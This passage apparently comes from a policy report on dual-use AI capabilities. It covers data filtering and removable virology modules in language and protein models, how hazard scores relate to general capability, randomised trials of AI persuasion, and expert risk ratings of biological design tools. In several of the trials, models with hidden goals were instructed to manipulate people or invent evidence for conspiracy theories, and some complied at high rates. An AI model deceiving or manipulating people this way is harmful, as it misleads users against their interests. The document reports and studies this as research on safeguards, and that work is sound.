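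Roland and colleagues used 2 million computer-written children's stories sorted into 48 topics, and left some topics out of the filtered models' training. A model that never trained on "A Deadline or Time Limit" still predicted stories on that topic as well as the ordinary model did 65% of the way through training, a ratio of 0.65. Performance on most omitted topics fell less. The ratio averaged 0.78 for omitted topics and 0.96 for topics the filtered models kept. The modular model's averages were almost the same, at 0.77 and 0.95.

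General skill evidently supplies much of the missing ability. A story about a deadline uses the same grammar and the same kinds of characters and events as other stories. Given an opening in which a boy has ten minutes left before a big event, one filtered model wrote a fluent continuation about baking snow cookies with a friend, in which only the deadline was missing.

Technical subjects have more content of their own. As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, filtered models fell further behind ordinary ones on the removed subjects, while the gap on general text stayed small. The modular model performed much like the filtered one at every size. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model improves on any subject mostly by learning how language works, which general text can teach, while a larger model also learns the subject's own content, which general text can't teach.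 In sample sentences, switching off a module made the model worse at predicting specialised terms but barely affected its predictions of ordinary words. The developer can also turn a module partly on. As the module's weight rose from zero to one, the virology ratio climbed steadily to about 0.98 and general performance did not change.

A developer who wants a topic to be thoroughly removable must accept a model that is somewhat worse at it when the module is on. In the story experiments, Roland and colleagues varied how often the shared part learned from the special topics. When it never did, the ratio was 0.69 for removed topics and 0.88 for kept ones. When it always did, the ratios rose to 0.89 and 1.04.

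Nobody has labelled all the text on the web by subject, so the team also ran the experiment with half the labels missing. The filtered model treated unlabelled virology papers as general text and learned from them, which left it with an average ratio of 0.85 on the subjects it was supposed to lack. The modular model's average was 0.60. Its modules had already begun to specialise, and Roland and colleagues think the modules therefore absorbed most of what the model learned from the unlabelled papers.

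All these figures measure how well a model predicts text. Roland and colleagues did not test whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. People who obtain an open-weight model can also reverse the removal, even when the developer did it during pretraining.

### Filtering viral proteins

Developers of biological design tools already filter their data. The training data for Evo 2, a genome model, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The training data for the open version of ESM3, a protein model, excludes a large set of viral proteins. Its developers found that this made the model much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins and only slightly worse with other proteins.

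In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested how such filtering works in models with 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which a computer can store as a string of letters, and a protein language model learns by filling in hidden letters. The researchers trained some models on the full collection of proteins and others on collections with progressively larger groups removed, from only the proteins of human-infecting viruses to all viral proteins and their close relatives.

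Filtering made the models worse at filling in viral proteins but left their performance on other proteins essentially unchanged. Widening the filter increased the damage to viral predictions, with diminishing returns. At 650 million parameters, removing 42 times as many entries made the damage only 1.6 times as large. When the researchers removed only some viruses, predictions worsened mostly for those viruses, so the models did not simply work out the missing proteins from related ones.

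The clearest comparison uses laboratory measurements of how changing single amino acids affects a protein. Maiwald and colleagues scored how closely each model's ranking of these changes matched the measured ranking, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. Between the smallest and largest model sizes, scores on non-viral proteins rose by 0.232 for the unfiltered models and 0.231 for the filtered models, which were trained without viral proteins. On viral proteins, scores rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models and 0.071 for the filtered ones. The filtered models therefore kept about 99% of the benefit of growing larger on non-viral proteins and 36% on viral ones.

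The second percentage is much less certain than the first. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 13% to 60%. It is based on 31 sets of viral measurements, compared with 186 non-viral sets, and the team had the resources to train each model only once. Most of the drop came from a single group of viruses, on which the unfiltered models had done unusually well. In the largest model, the researchers could be confident of a drop only for that group. A filter's effect may therefore be large for one kind of virus and very small for another.

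A third test measured how well the models predict which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. At 3 billion parameters, the model trained without viral proteins lost 2.8 percentage points of precision on viral proteins and gained 0.6 on others. None of these tests measures danger. Maiwald and colleagues point out that no benchmark yet connects such scores to biological risk, so experts who rate the models have to judge that risk themselves.

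### Do hazard scores only measure general capability?

A regulator might prefer to restrict any model that scores above some limit on a test of hazardous knowledge. If those scores simply rise with general capability, the rule would restrict every strong model, and the test would add nothing to a measure of general capability.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) developed a way to check this for any safety test. They gathered the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and common sense. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the scores that best captured how the models differed. This sum accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capabilities score. They ranked the models by that score and by the safety test, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed.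 The result is 100% for identical rankings and −100% for opposite ones.

Ren and colleagues cited, as an example of a high correlation, the 81.5% between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. They treated anything under 40% as low. The general benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Two popular tests of how well a model matches human preferences had correlations of 78.7% and 62.1% with general capability. Some developers had presented progress on such tests as progress on safety, but a company could make that progress just by training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues scored every test so that higher meant safer, so a hazardous-knowledge test would show a strong negative correlation if more capable models knew more dangerous things.

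Even a very strong correlation between two abilities across ordinary models would not show that they are inseparable. Developers train most models on similar text, and a model that learns more from it tends to learn more of everything. Filtering experiments change the text but keep the model's size and the amount of training the same, and they can lower one score much more than another. O'Brien and colleagues' better-targeted filter cut the hazard score by 9 points and MMLU by 0.1. The unfiltered protein models improved on both viral and non-viral proteins as they grew, but without viral data most of the viral improvement disappeared. Ren and colleagues counted MedQA, a set of questions in the style of American medical licensing exams, among their 12 measures of general capability, yet Rathi and Radford's filtered models scored near chance on it and did about as well as before in other subjects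 outside biology.

However, some of the link is real. General skill must account for at least part of the 36% that the filtered protein models kept, and part of the 9 points above chance that remained after O'Brien and colleagues' filtering. The tests add to the problem, since O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original version of WMDP-Bio. They dropped the items that three other models could answer without seeing the question. A regulator using such a test would need to do something similar, or the rule would partly restrict models for their test-taking skill.

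### Subjects and purposes

These methods separate what a model learns by subject, not by purpose. Roland and colleagues, for example, included Lisp to stand for specialised or private code, and their method treats it exactly as it treats virology. The procedure uses the label on each batch of text to choose which module learns from it and doesn't measure harm, so a developer who labelled recipes would get a removable cookery module.

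So removing a virology module also removes the good uses of virology. Roland and colleagues say that the knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed to make biological weapons, although they did not test their models on vaccines. They trained a single cybersecurity module on papers about operating systems, networks, security and cryptography, so we can't tell from the experiment whether anyone could remove the ability to find software flaws and keep the ability to fix them. They warn that where a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, "clean separation may be impossible regardless of method".

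A model that lacks knowledge of a subject is also worse at distinguishing between requests within it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The version with placeholders refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable rise in other refusals. But filtered models were worse than the unfiltered one at telling text about neurology from text about infectious disease, and telling a vaccine researcher's request from a poisoner's would be harder still. The filtered models could recognise that text was medical, apparently because it was unfamiliar, but not much more.

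*ConceptGuard* tests whether machine unlearning can remove harmful uses of a concept while keeping harmless ones. The benchmark contains 2,583 pairs of examples, each with a harmful and a harmless use of the same concept. It covers 68 concepts, with cybersecurity the most common. Researchers trained models on both uses, then applied four unlearning methods to remove the harmful one. In one case, they scored how closely a small model's answers matched the wording of the examples, from 0 to 1. Unlearning cut the score from 0.68 to 0.12 on harmful questions, but also from 0.70 to 0.09 on harmless ones. Results varied between models and concepts, but overall the methods distinguished the two uses much less well than a reference model trained only on the harmless examples. The reference model's performance suggests that purposes can be separated when somebody has already sorted the examples. Virology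 papers are rarely sorted this way, because the same page may serve both purposes.

Anderljung and Hazell's misuse-use trade-off shows what removing a subject from a model can achieve. Suppose a model produces 10,000 units of benefit, 100 of them from virology, and virology also causes all the harm in question. A filter that removes 90% of the virology and damages nothing else loses 90 units, which is under 1% of the model's benefit. It also prevents 90% of the harm, so it is worth having only if the total harm exceeds 100 units, meaning that virology does more harm than good. Better filters can do less damage to the rest of the model, but they don't change the ratio of harm to benefit within virology.

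Controlling access can change that balance. Rathi and Radford suggest offering a filtered model to the public and a complete one to trusted users, and Roland and colleagues' modules would let a company do this with a single model. Suppose that laboratories the company can vet produce 80 of the 100 units of benefit and none of the harm. If only those laboratories keep the module, the restriction removes 18 units of benefit instead of 90, and it is worthwhile once virology does more than 20 units of harm. The improvement comes entirely from vetting customers, so a dishonest scientist at a vetted laboratory would still have access to the harmful uses along with the good ones.

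## Persuasion: trials with human participants

Data filtering is unlikely to work on persuasion as a whole, but a regulator might still hope to restrict the kind that leads people to believe falsehoods. This would work only if misleading people is a different ability from informing them. Researchers can test this by having the same AI model try to mislead some people and inform others, assigned at random, and measuring how much each group's beliefs change.

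### Arguing for and against the same theory

The best-known early trial tested only a beneficial use of persuasion. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people who believed a conspiracy theory explained their evidence to GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, which replied with counterarguments fitted to that evidence. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a briefing for journalists, the trial had 2,190 participants and reduced their belief by an average of 20%, an effect that lasted at least two months. People who talked to the model about an unrelated topic hardly changed their minds. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true and none as false. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) later applied the approach to theories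 about events still in progress.

The 2024 result may mean that people respond to good evidence, or that they respond to a fluent supply of evidence whether or not it is good. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this by giving the same model opposite goals. They recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory, rating its truth between 25 and 75 out of 100, and randomly assigned each person to a model that argued for or against the theory. They chose people who were unsure because committed believers and sceptics differ in many other ways, which would have confused the comparison.

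The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o, and the fourth used newer models from four companies. The table gives the average change in belief, in points out of 100. For cases where the model promoted the theory, it also gives the share of the model's supporting claims that an automated fact-checker rated false.

| Model | Instruction | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for |
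|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | May invent evidence | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | May invent evidence | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, standard | Accurate claims only | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | May invent evidence | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | May invent evidence | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | May invent evidence | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

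When GPT-4o was allowed to invent evidence, it was about as effective at increasing people's belief in a conspiracy theory as at reducing it. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory whatever its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points even among people assigned to hear the case for it.

Because the skill is the same and only the goal differs, this comparison can show whether persuasive ability is more effective when used for the truth. On average it was not, but the truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. In the fourth, participants wrote mock social-media posts before and after the conversation. Arguing against a theory cut the share who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points, while arguing for it had much less effect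 on posting. A second conversation that corrected the false claims also left people believing the theory less than they had at the start. But that correction came straight after the deception, and someone misled outside an experiment might never receive one.

People report their own belief in a conspiracy theory and lose no money by changing it. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, used a quiz that paid for correct answers. Of 888 quiz-takers, 180 worked alone. The others chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid to persuade, who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. People followed Claude's advice 89% of the time when it was truthful and 46% when it was deceptive. That gap is a poor measure of their preference for truth, because people working alone got 70%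 of the questions right, so most who followed truthful advice would have given that answer anyway. Claude's truthful advice raised accuracy 12 points above the solo group's, and its deceptive advice lowered it by 15. Human persuaders raised or lowered it by about 8. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI also beat expert persuaders in four trials of typed conversation.

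### Training a model to persuade

To assess a rule about research, we need instead to compare a model trained specifically to persuade with the same model without that training. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports this comparison as part of three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants discussed an issue with a model for about nine minutes, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. Averaged across conditions, the conversations moved opinions by 9.4 percentage points. One month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

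The researchers used records of earlier conversations to steer models towards replies likely to change opinions. This made open-weight models 2.3 points more persuasive. One small enough to run on a laptop became about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. The method also reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Commercial models became only about 0.6 points more persuasive.

OpenAI's ordinary product development had a larger effect. Of two GPT-4o releases seven months apart and apparently similar in size, the newer was 3.5 points more persuasive, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI presumably did not update GPT-4o to mislead people about politics. A rule aimed at persuasion research would have restricted the smaller gain in persuasiveness but not this one.

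Comparing trained and untrained models shows that training lowers accuracy, but not why. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models persuaded best when they supplied many checkable claims. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions. In the most persuasive conditions, models made about 22 claims per conversation, compared with an average of 5.6, and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with 16%. The errors may have been a by-product of making so many claims. A public-health agency could use the same training to persuade parents to vaccinate their children, though it would need to check the model's claims.

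### What deception adds

Researchers can test whether falsehoods contribute to persuasion by comparing a truthful model with one that is free to deceive. In one test, Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. But the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a stronger comparison in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). They studied 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, who considered a public policy, an investment or a dietary supplement. Some talked to a version of Gemini 3 Pro that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as false promises. Others talked to a version that had a hidden goal but was instructed not to deceive. A third group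 read one-sided information cards.

In the policy conversations, the version of the model told to manipulate used manipulative tactics in 30% of its replies, and the other version did so in 9%. Yet the two did not differ significantly in how many people changed their minds about a policy, strengthened their views, signed a petition or donated money. In the investment task, the manipulative version strengthened more people's existing views, but was no better at reversing them or at getting people to stake money. It also reversed more people's preferences about supplements. More frequent manipulation therefore made some difference, but less than one might expect.

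In a study of conspiracy theories, by contrast, Costello and colleagues told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate claims, and its effect in favour of the theories fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, while its effect against them hardly changed. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, the model made no real case for it, and often argued against it while setting out the facts. Where it did make a case, its effect was 64% of what it had been without the instruction. The truthful and unrestricted models were tested on people recruited at different times, so this evidence is less reliable than a comparison within one randomised experiment.

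The results probably differ because the models were defending different kinds of conclusions, and deception seems to help most when the conclusion is false. Someone can argue for or against a tax using only true facts. But the automated fact-checker rated 91% of the participants' conspiracy theories as false, so a truthful model had fewer facts it could use to defend them.

Even so, a ban on false statements would not stop a model from misleading people, because it can select true facts and leave out the context that would make them harmless. In the most accurate quarter of standard GPT-4o's conversations promoting a theory, where a fact-checker could find little to correct, belief still rose by 11.5 points.

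### Surveys and ordinary use

Most of these trials paid participants for one short conversation and measured their beliefs immediately afterwards. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a general-purpose chatbot, gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it, then randomly divided them into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's position on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of these groups had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

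Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point. Velez and colleagues also contrast the small effect of the hidden persuasion with earlier survey trials that used AI conversations to counter conspiracy theories. Nine of those trials reduced belief by an average of 0.45 standard deviations.

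The main obstacle was that basic income never came up in conversation for 40% of the people assigned to the hidden treatment, even after the researchers added features that encouraged people to talk about economics. Even if the whole effect came from the other 60%, it would be only about 0.06 standard deviations among them. The timing also favoured the open conversation, because people answered questions about basic income immediately after it.

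Velez and colleagues conclude that survey trials probably overstate the danger to democracy. That seems right for a chatbot that has to wait for a user to bring up politics, but it is less reassuring about fraud, because a swindler chooses the subject and starts the conversation. None of these trials tested whether a model could persuade someone to hand over their savings. In Akbulut and colleagues' American trials, participants could give up at most a bonus of a few dollars.

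Repeated use may also give people a chance to notice deception. Over Liu and colleagues' ten-question quiz, people's willingness to follow Claude fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question when it argued for wrong answers, but did not fall significantly when it argued for right ones. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied this directly with assistants whose earlier advice was always right or always wrong. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the unreliable assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%, a difference that could be due to chance. People can quickly learn to distrust a deceptive adviser on a quiz that shows them the answers, but a voter or a patient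 may not find out who was right for years, if ever.

### A skill with only harmful uses?

Persuasion that depends on deception is the best candidate for a skill with only harmful uses. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as persuasion that bypasses a person's ability to reason, and they count the attempt as a harm even when it fails. (The EU's ban on some manipulative AI practices also requires actual or likely significant harm.) On that definition, manipulating someone is always at least partly wrong, but the ability to manipulate can have good uses.

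A bank, for example, could train its staff with a chatbot that plays a convincing swindler, as long as the staff agreed to the exercise and the bank explained the tricks afterwards. People who study resistance to persuasion need persuasive models too. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that people who first read a general warning were better protected against a model's attempts to change their views than people who did not. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), one version of a shopping assistant hid its attempts to promote sponsored products, so that researchers could compare covert selling with labelled advertising. Costello and colleagues had to let a model make things up before they could discover that telling it to be accurate weakens its arguments for false claims.

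These uses pass the narrower version of the demand test, which assumes that the tool itself can do no harm but leaves other harms in place. The bank would still want its practice swindler even if the program could never cheat anyone, because human swindlers would still exist. A criminal would have no use for such a program. Deceptive persuasion is therefore not strictly single-purpose, but it is highly use-specific. The legitimate users are few, and most could work under supervision, so restricting everyone else's access would block little legitimate work.

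The scope of such a restriction is harder to define. There is a good case that persuasion is one general skill. GPT-4o was about equally effective at arguing for and against conspiracy theories, and a version with its safeguards removed did not promote them significantly better than the standard one. The training that made political models more persuasive also worked across a wide range of issues. If these results are typical, a researcher who improves a model's ability to explain vaccines also improves its ability to frighten people about them.

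However, a short instruction to be accurate made GPT-4o much less able to promote false theories but barely reduced its ability to correct them. GPT-5.2 behaved similarly without the instruction. So developers can discourage deceptive persuasion while keeping most of the useful kind. The filtering experiments were less successful at separating the good and bad uses of virology.

Both arguments can be correct, because the first is about what a model can do and the second is about what it does in practice. GPT-4o kept the ability to invent evidence when it was told to be accurate, and used it again when the instruction changed. A company that runs its own model can set and enforce the instruction, but a person who downloads an open-weight model can leave it out. The trials therefore support rules about how companies deploy persuasive models much more strongly than rules about who may study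 persuasion.

### How OpenAI and Google classify the risk

OpenAI and Google both publish frameworks that list the capabilities they test for severe risks, and they have moved in opposite directions on persuasion. An early version of OpenAI's framework, from late 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped persuasion that April. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that OpenAI would deal with it through rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal.

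The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists five conditions for tracking a risk: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. None of these conditions concerns whether the capability has good uses, and OpenAI calls the categories it still tracks "dual-use". The change therefore did not mean that OpenAI considered persuasion harmless or the remaining categories only harmful.

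Google DeepMind (2025) added "harmful manipulation" to its framework in September. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, published in April, keeps the category but marks it "exploratory". The category covers models with enough manipulative ability to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and so cause severe additional harm. Google recommends fairly modest protection against theft for these models because it expects that the harm will develop slowly and that society can defend itself.

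In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind separates manipulation from beneficial persuasion, which uses facts to help people choose in their own interest. The distinction is sensible, but the company's tests can apply it only in part. Akbulut and colleagues count manipulative tactics separately from changes in belief and behaviour. They call the second measure "persuasive efficacy" because a person may change their mind in response to honest arguments, manipulative ones or both. A high score would therefore show that a model was persuasive, but not that manipulation was the reason.

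These categories also do not predict how a company's models behave. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion, yet its model refused to mislead people more often than Google's did. In Costello and colleagues' fourth experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 attempted to promote the conspiracy theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was told to, compared with 88% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. This does not show that Google broke its own policy, which concerns much more severe harm.

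## Biological design tools: expert risk ratings

Much of the evidence on biological design tools is expert judgement. Researchers can measure persuasion by testing it on volunteers, but they could not ethically run a trial to see whether an AI model helps people start an epidemic. Instead, specialists read what is public about a tool, estimate how much it could help someone with bad intentions, and rate it.

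Some of these tools make predictions. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape into which a protein will fold from its sequence of amino acids. Others take a goal, such as a protein that sticks to a particular molecule, and propose designs that might achieve it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews the results so far. ESM3 produced a working fluorescent protein that shared only 58% of its sequence with the closest known one. AlphaProteo, another Google DeepMind model, designed proteins that bound to seven targets 3 to 300 times as strongly as designs from earlier methods. Many drugs work by binding to a protein, so designing proteins that bind well is useful in medicine.

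The same prediction about how a molecule behaves can be used for medicine or for harm. Chan and colleagues recount that during the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used protein language models to predict which variants would thrive or escape people's immunity, and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Both a vaccine maker and someone hoping to defeat the current vaccine would want to know which mutations would make it fail.

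### A drug-discovery model that found poisons

The best-known demonstration of this problem came from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company that uses AI to look for new medicines. The company had a model that steered its search away from toxic molecules. The Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, then organised a conference on how people might misuse such technology. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) reported in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* that the company could make the model steer the search towards toxic molecules instead. According to Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions*, the model took six hours to produce the list of predicted toxins that Anderljung and Hazell cite. The team did not make any of them.

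The result soon reached policymakers. *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), a notice from King's College London, Lentzos's university, called it a "wake-up call" for those using AI to discover drugs. Ekins, the company's chief executive, set out the case in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a set of slides now hosted by the US National Academies, which advise the government on science. The result has been a standard example in writing on AI policy ever since.

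Critics thought it showed less than the publicity suggested. von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre". The title of the Asimov Press essay emphasizes the people who decide what to do with such a list. Both points are fair. A long list of new poisons adds little for someone who could not make the old ones, and turning a prediction into a weapon takes much more work.

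But these objections concern how much danger the model adds. The result is stronger evidence about the model's purpose, because a model can avoid toxic molecules only if it can identify them. Removing that ability would also remove the safety check. A drug company would want the model even if nobody wanted to make poisons, so the model is far from single-purpose.

### The Global Risk Index

One company's model is weak evidence about a whole field. The Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools covers far more of the field. RAND Europe, a policy research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published it in 2025. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), a presentation by a RAND researcher, explains how the team built the index.

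They started with eight categories, including protein engineering, vaccine design, predicting pathogens' properties and automating experiments. A literature search found 890 tools, experts supplied 196 more, and a targeted search added 45, for a total of 1,131 tools from 76 countries. Chan and colleagues give the total as 1,107. The team judged that 367 of these tools might have leading capabilities, then cut them to a "minimal set" of 57, chosen to cover a range of tasks, technical designs and possible misuses. Most of the 57 had appeared in the previous 18 months.

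The team assessed each of the 57 tools for capabilities that could matter for misuse, and for maturity and availability. They combined the two assessments into one score and sorted the tools into three bands. The numbers for the top two bands come from RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, which describes a planned successor to the index.

| Band | Tools | Share of the 57 |
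|---|---|---|
| Red: action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber: consider action, case by case | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action required | 29 | 51% |

Chan and colleagues report that 82.5% of the 57 tools had at least one open-source component and that 61.5% of the top band, which would be 8 of the 13, were fully open source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the 61.5% figure as a sign that malicious actors could get hold of such tools. It adds that only 3% of the 375 biological AI tools in a separate survey had any safeguards.

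The 23% Red share comes from a hand-picked group of leading tools, so it is weak evidence about the field as a whole. If none of the other 1,074 tools would have been rated Red, the share among all 1,131 would be about 1%. The true share could be much higher, but nobody has rated those other tools.

The figure for open Red tools also needs careful interpretation because availability counts towards the composite score, so an open tool can reach Red with weaker abilities than a closed one would need. A better test of developers' caution is whether they hold back the tools with the most worrying abilities. Apparently they do not, since Chan and colleagues report that the index showed no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and its accessibility.

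### Whether any tool has only harmful uses

The index's three bands don't show whether a tool has only harmful uses, because the scores cover what a tool might contribute to misuse and how easily people can get it, but not the good it does. Two equally available tools that could help an attacker equally would get the same score, even if one had shortened the development of several vaccines and the other had never helped anybody. In terms of Anderljung and Hazell's misuse-use trade-off, the index informs the estimate of harm but not the estimate of benefit. Zakaria recommends adding cost–benefit analysis to future assessments, which would fill part of this gap.

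RAND's published material does not indicate that any of the Red tools has only harmful uses. RAND says several have functions such as predicting mutations that may help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity, which is close to what vaccine researchers wanted from protein models during the pandemic.

Chan and colleagues graded ten capabilities and listed a beneficial use for each. They rated four as high risk, one as between moderate and high, three as moderate and two as low. The four high-risk capabilities are gene editing, which can lead to therapies; modifying gene sequences, which can make a gene work better in a cell; altering what proteins do, which yields enzymes and drugs; and automating laboratory experiments, which makes them quicker and easier to reproduce. The capability between moderate and high is predicting biological risk. Its main use is defensive, since it helps people judge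 which sequences are unsafe to release, but an attacker could use it too.

They also argue that a capability has no fixed level of risk. Protein design poses a moderate risk on its own, but is more worrying when the user can also have DNA made, works inside a trusted institution, or lets an automated system carry out the work. The Belfer Center, a policy institute at Harvard, similarly argues that across the field, AI models, biological datasets and manufacturing are each useful alone, and the risk comes from combining them. If that is right, anyone looking for harmful-only tools would need to examine combinations rather than individual tools, because someone might combine parts that each have an innocent purpose into something that plausibly has none.

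The two sets of ratings only partly agree. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, note that protein engineering had more items needing immediate action than any other category in the index. Chan and colleagues put protein design in their moderate tier, but altering a protein's function in their high tier. Some of the difference arises because the index counts tools, while Chan and colleagues grade abilities. Still, a regulator asking whether protein design is dangerous would get a different answer depending on which ratings they used. Chan and colleagues describe their tiers as a heuristic that has not been validated as a scoring system.

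### Judging tools from what is public

An expert rating depends on which experts are asked and what they know. RAND's *Assessing the Impacts of Technology Maturity and Diffusion* (Del Castello and Willis, 2025) demonstrates a repeatable way to turn expert opinion into estimates of how technology changes the ability to develop biological agents, and suggests that later work consult a broader variety of experts. A small group of specialists who read the same journals and attend the same workshops may agree for reasons that have little to do with the tools.

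Raters also work mostly from published information. Smith, Rose and colleagues defend this choice in *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, written for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. An evaluation directly tests what a model can do, while a risk assessment draws on the literature and on conversations with people who know the tools. They consider risk assessment an effective and feasible alternative. It certainly takes less work, since the tools have different inputs and outputs and each would need its own test. It also avoids realistic tests of dangerous abilities, which might themselves create dangerous information. However, it leaves raters dependent on developers' accounts of their own work, which tend to feature the successes.

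Outsiders cannot easily check the ratings. The index does not name its 57 tools, and Manlangit and colleagues think this is deliberate, because a public list of the most dangerous ones could help people who want to misuse them. Their own weekend hackathon project had to use a substitute list. They started with 361 protein-engineering models in a public database and could assign 103 to a country, including 42 to the United States and 11 to Britain. They acknowledge that the list omits some influential tools. Secrecy is probably the right choice here, but it leaves the developer of a tool rated Red with no public reasoning to dispute, and sceptics cannot tell whether the experts overestimated or underestimated the risks.

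The larger problem is that all these ratings concern potential harm. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found no known case in which anyone had used an AI biological tool to cause real-world harm, and called for empirical study of every step from malicious intent to a biological agent. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) describes five attempts, since disclosed by Anthropic, in which users hid their countries while asking its chatbot, Claude, for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. These are better evidence of intent than any rating, but they involved a general-purpose model, so they provide little evidence of how often people try to misuse the specialist tools in the index.

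Trials of chatbots also suggest that ability on a computer may not carry over to the laboratory. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised study of 153 people in which access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve beginners' success at laboratory tasks, although they made modest progress on some intermediate steps. In a 2026 study of biological tasks performed entirely on a computer, beginners with a language model were about four times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. Models have improved since both studies. An expert who rates a design tool is judging the computer work, where AI helps most, and has to guess how much the tool would help in the laboratory.

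Ratings also go out of date quickly. In its 2025 report on AI in the life sciences, a committee of the US National Academies concluded that no available tool could design a new, working virus from scratch, because the necessary data did not exist. Researchers soon used the genome models Evo and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of them worked in the laboratory. This does not clearly contradict the committee, because the researchers started from a well-known bacteriophage, and Chan and colleagues cite later work which found that the designs stayed close to known sequences. They also say that no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen that then worked. Still, a regulator who had read only the committee's conclusion might not have expected working bacteriophages so soon. RAND calls existing assessments "mostly static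 and descriptive", and intends its successor to update continuously.

### Thresholds agreed in advance

A risk rating doesn't specify what anyone should do about the risk. An "if-then" rule names a capability in advance, along with the response that should follow if a tool acquires it. The National Academies committee recommended a version based on data. It asked the US Department of Defense and the government's AI Safety Institute to monitor which biological datasets exist and how good they are. If a certain dataset appears, officials should begin to look for the capability that a model could learn from it, so the dataset can act as an early warning before anyone has trained the model.

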